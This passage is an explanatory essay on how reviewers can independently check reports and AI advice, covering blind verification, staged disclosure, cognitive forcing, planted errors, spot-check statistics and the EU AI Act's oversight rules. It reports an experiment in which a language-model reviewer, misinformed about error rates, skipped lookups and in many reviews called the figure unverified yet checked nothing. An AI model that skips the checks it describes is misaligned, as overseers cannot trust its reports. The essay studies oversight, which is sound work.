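*A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes a six-month period in which the US Army's crime laboratory used blind verification for every fingerprint comparison in its casework. The second examiner received only the print from the crime scene and the known prints that the first examiner had compared with it. The laboratory withheld the first examiner's notes and conclusion, and did not disclose whether the known prints came from a database search or from someone such as the victim. The second examiner could ask for relevant details, such as the surface the print was on. The two examiners then compared their conclusions and resolved any conflict under the laboratory's usual rules.

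If a laboratory sends a second examiner only the comparisons it judged to be matches, that examiner can guess the first examiner's answer without seeing it, so it matters that the laboratory sends every comparison.

The FBI introduced blind verification after it wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield. In *The Scientific Process of Blind Verification* (2011), Suchma, of the FBI Laboratory, wrote that scientists should ask whether such a change had improved outcomes. OSAC, a group of forensic science committees run by the US standards agency NIST, wrote in *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) that blind verification of fingerprints is costly and that it is unclear whether it is more accurate than open verification. OSAC knew of no complete, well-designed and published comparison, and it acknowledged that its own guidance recommends blind verification without supporting data.

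Blinding might not have helped Mayfield, because it removes a colleague's influence but can't correct a mistake that the evidence itself invites.

The best data come from breast screening, where two people read each woman's mammograms. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed records of 1.1 million women in England and compared their results with a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues. In the Dutch programme, second readers could see the first reader's decision only in alternate months, over about 87,000 screens. In England, screening centres and their readers chose whether to blind the second reader.

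| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded | England, blinded | England, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Blinding raised the recall rate in the Netherlands but was associated with a lower rate in England, probably because the two programmes handled disagreements between readers differently. The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader was suspicious, so an unblinded second reader who dropped her suspicion after seeing the first reader's all-clear prevented a recall. English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a panel, so an unblinded second reader who went along with the first reader's recall prevented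 anyone else from reconsidering it.

In the English data, among women attending their first screening, second readers agreed with a first reader's recall 74.7 percent of the time when they could see it and 69.8 percent when they could not. When the first reader gave an all-clear, second readers recalled about 2.3 percent of women whether or not they could see that decision. Readers in England therefore seem to have copied some false alarms but not missed cancers, whereas the Dutch results suggest that blinding also reduces missed cancers.

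Neither study is conclusive. In the Dutch study, the difference in cancers found per 1,000 screens could be due to chance, although the difference in the share of cancers found probably was not. In England, the *first* readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09 percent against 5.35). Blinding the second reader can hardly explain that difference, so some of the apparent benefit may reflect differences between centres. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar drop in recalls at six centres that used both methods.

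A blind second reading takes as much work as the first. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 Dutch screens, second readers found 82 cancers that the first readers had missed, and recalled another 530 women who did not have cancer. That is about 1,200 second readings for each additional cancer found. A screening programme may find this worthwhile because one reading is quick. A second accident investigation could take days, so the plant might reserve it for serious accidents and a random sample of the rest.

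Besides withholding the first investigator's conclusion, the plant would have to avoid hinting at it in the second investigator's instructions. An investigator asked to "assess the operator's response" can guess what the first one decided. Asking them to "explain why the tank overflowed" would reveal less.

### Staged disclosure

Itiel Dror and other researchers proposed a less expensive method for forensic laboratories, called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner eventually sees most of the relevant information, but in a fixed order:

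1. The examiner studies the material from the crime scene alone, and records its features and how clear they are.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's sample and compares the two.
3. If the comparison changes the examiner's view of the original material, the examiner may revise the first record only within set limits, and must leave the original entry visible.
4. Any other information that the examiner needs comes later, and information irrelevant to the task never comes at all.

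If the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case had taken the first step and listed the features of the blurred print before looking at Mayfield's print, a later reader could have seen which features they added afterward.

At the plant, a colleague could give the manager the two logs and ask her to write her own timeline. She would then receive the investigator's timeline and, finally, his conclusion. She would notice the false valve time when she compared the timelines. She would notice the alarm only if the colleague had included the maintenance log, so whoever prepares the material can leave something out, just as the investigator did.

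The method is supported more by evidence that context changes judgments than by trials of the whole sequence. Order alone may achieve little, since sentencing demands influenced judges who had already read the case. Those judges had not written down a sentence before they encountered the demand, so the written record in step 1 may matter more than the order.

The method takes less work than a second investigation, but someone other than the reviewer has to sort the file. In a small office, the investigator may be the only person who knows the file well enough to sort it.

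### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

In a simple version of the same idea for AI advice, the reviewer answers first, sees the AI's answer and then decides whether to change her own. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an influential early test in which online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. Psychologists call such requirements *cognitive forcing*.

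| | Picked the right ingredient, all questions | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing methods recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong (19 of 41 percentage points), but they made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

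Later tests with professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it slightly less often, on 89 percent of findings versus 91. They then revised only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95 percent of those that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were, at 94 percent versus 90. Where the correct answer was clearest, answering first improved accuracy from 62 to 66 percent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96 to 94 percent when the AI was right.

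The radiologists now stuck to their own first answers, so one anchor seems to have replaced another. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. All these results are tentative because there were only 19 participants.

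Physicians were more willing to change their answers in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). Seventy physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's assessment and 82 percent afterwards. Those who saw the assessment first scored 85 percent, and the difference between 82 and 85 could easily be chance. In the group that answered first, the AI's advice raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

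On those two parts, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's advice first did 8.9 percentage points better than those who answered first. Answering first is therefore a disadvantage when the AI is good. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers influenced the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the program along with the case, and its instructions told it to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the list it was meant to produce independently included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When it had not seen a physician's answers, its list included all three of the diagnoses a physician had made alone only 3 percent of the time. A manager who wants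 a second opinion from software should therefore give it the logs without her own conclusion.

Other recent results vary:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had made their own estimates first still moved about halfway to the AI's, with an average weight of advice of 0.51.
- *Thinking Twice* (2026) reports an experiment with 130 people in which those who answered first outperformed both people without AI and people who had its help from the start. They also used more prompts.
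- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy demanding thought.

Having reviewers record their own answer before they read a report probably reduces uncritical copying in some tasks, but they may then reject good corrections as well as bad ones. The most dependable benefit is a record of the reviewer's independent opinion. If a plant manager writes "the alarm failed" before reading the report and later decides to blame the operator, the plant's director can read both judgments, provided the organisation keeps her first answer as well as her final one.

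The manager has to look at the record before she can write down a judgment, and that may take hours. In a shorter version, before opening the report, she would list the safeguards that should have stopped the overflow. She would probably list a high-level alarm, and would then notice that the report doesn't mention one. None of these experiments tested such a list.

### Planted errors and accountability

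An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding some deliberately. If the plant puts 20 false statements into copies of old reports and the manager finds six, her detection rate is 30 percent. If she also finds three genuine errors, the best estimate is that the reports contained about ten (3 ÷ 0.3), of which seven remain.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the manager's true detection rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. The planted errors must also be about as hard to find as real ones. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had a language model check them. The model corrected 89 percent of the figures that belonged to another company, which were easier to spot because they appeared twice in the brief, but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds of wrong figures.

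The plant could also test the manager with omissions. For example, it could take a sound report in which an alarm failure was important, delete every reference to the alarm, and see whether the manager asks about it.

Someone has to write the planted errors, keep a list of them and make sure nobody acts on a doctored report. Using old reports is safer than using live ones, but a manager who realises she is being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

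Researchers have tried a related method with fingerprints. The examiner receives the suspect's print mixed with "fillers", similar prints that the laboratory knows do not match. If the examiner matches a filler, the laboratory knows immediately that it is a mistake. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested this on 347 undergraduates, using three fillers per case. With fillers, the students wrongly matched an innocent suspect in 13 percent of the relevant trials, compared with 36 percent when they saw only the suspect's print. But they also identified the guilty suspect less often, in 39 percent of trials instead of 68 percent.

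The fillers made a match with the suspect more informative. Matches were 2.9 times as common for guilty suspects as for innocent ones, compared with 1.9 times with the standard method. The feedback was meant to make participants less overconfident, but they became more overconfident, perhaps because the task was harder. Forensic science students in a second experiment were also more overconfident with fillers. Trained examiners would presumably choose fillers far less often than these novices did.

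Feedback may matter more when reviewers have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students use an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not accountable for either. The aid was much simpler than a modern language model, and the students did not have professional careers at stake.

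What a reviewer is accountable for probably matters too. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. The plant could ask the manager to write down what she examined whether she approves or objects, so that the two take more similar effort.

### What a clean spot check proves

A reviewer who can't check every claim can check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the claims is wrong and she recognises every error she looks at. The chance that *n* checks find nothing wrong is:

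(1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper limit on the error rate, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded. Sixty clean checks therefore put the error rate below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. If more than 5 percent of the claims were wrong, all sixty checks would come out clean less than one time in twenty.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate could be zero. It also applies to a very large number of claims. If a reviewer checks 60 of a paper's 147 numbers and finds no errors, the limit is somewhat lower, at five wrong numbers in the whole paper, or 3.4 percent.

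Reviewers do not notice every error they look at. If the manager notices only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes roughly 3 ÷ (n × d). With the 30 percent detection rate from the planted-error example, sixty clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 16 percent.

| Clean checks | Upper limit if she notices every error | Upper limit if she notices 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 46% |
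| 60 | 5% | 16% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 5% |

She would need about 200 clean checks to support the claim that 60 seemed to support. Her sample also has to be random, because if she checks the most prominent figures, or those with the most convenient links, the limit applies only to claims like those.

Lijo uses the same rule to ask when it is safe to stop checking altogether. In his model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below this threshold:

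average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an error that escapes − cost of fixing it during review)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix during review and 600 to deal with later, so checking can be skipped only if the error rate is below 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 percent. Showing that a drafting system meets that threshold would take 352 consecutive clean drafts, all thoroughly checked, so reviewers would have to do a lot of checking before they could justify stopping.

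Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer overestimates the author. The reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The model checked briefs containing nine figures against company filings, and could look up one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours.

In one test, 30 percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the error rate, it checked thoroughly and no errors got through. When Lijo told it that only 3 percent were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 9 of 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. Wrong figures got through only when the reviewer hadn't looked up a line that would have exposed the mistake.

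Given what Lijo had told the model, skipping the check made sense. A full check would take 27 minutes, while a 3 percent chance of a 600-minute error meant an expected loss of 18 minutes. A reviewer can therefore let many errors through without any anchoring if somebody has misinformed her about the author's record. Adding a warning to treat that record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing. People may respond differently, since they rarely work from such explicit estimates.

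A reviewer who correctly checked every claim in the overflow report would still miss the disabled alarm, because the report never mentions it. Reviewers cannot infer from a low error rate among the stated claims how much the report leaves out.

The manager could sample from the record instead, and check whether the report accounts for each entry she draws. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used much the same method to find out how many transcripts they were missing. Sampling works well when many entries are missing, as they were in that case, but badly when the only missing entry is a decisive one. If the logs have 3,000 entries and one records the disabled alarm, a random sample of 60 has a 2 percent chance of including it. It would be faster to list every log the plant keeps and ask which ones the investigator never opened.

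### Article 14 and the case against oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

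Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it, since wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. The article also covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The word "separately" does not clearly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer, so a check made with knowledge of that answer might be enough.

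In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that rules like these can do harm. He says that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, since an official will supposedly catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the official can take the blame for a system that other people chose and built.

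One reply is that weak review is better than none. The manager who copies the report's conclusion 70 percent of the time still catches 24 percent of the wrong reports, and without her the plant would catch none. Green could accept this and still object to how the plant uses the manager's signature. If the plant would never have bought the software without a promise of human review, it has to compare the 24 percent she catches with the risks of using the software at all, not only with catching none.

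Defenders of oversight can also argue that a named reviewer gives the operator someone to appeal to. That is valuable if the reviewer can reopen the file and change the result, but if she only signed it, the operator can complain to her without getting the evidence re-examined.

A stronger reply is to keep the oversight requirement but make organisations prove that their reviewers can do the job. Green himself proposes something close to this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and to let the public review that case before they go ahead. Planted errors and comparison groups could provide some of the evidence. A company that found its reviewers noticed 30 percent of serious errors would have to improve the review, limit what the software does, or explain why 30 percent is enough.

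Green's pessimism may also apply more to some kinds of review than others. Many government algorithms predict what someone will do, and an official reviewing a prediction can't yet check it against what happened. The plant manager can check a valve time against a log in a minute. She is in a much better position than the official when the report is short and she can open the evidence, but her position is similar to the official's when the record runs to 1,300 transcripts that nobody has time to read.
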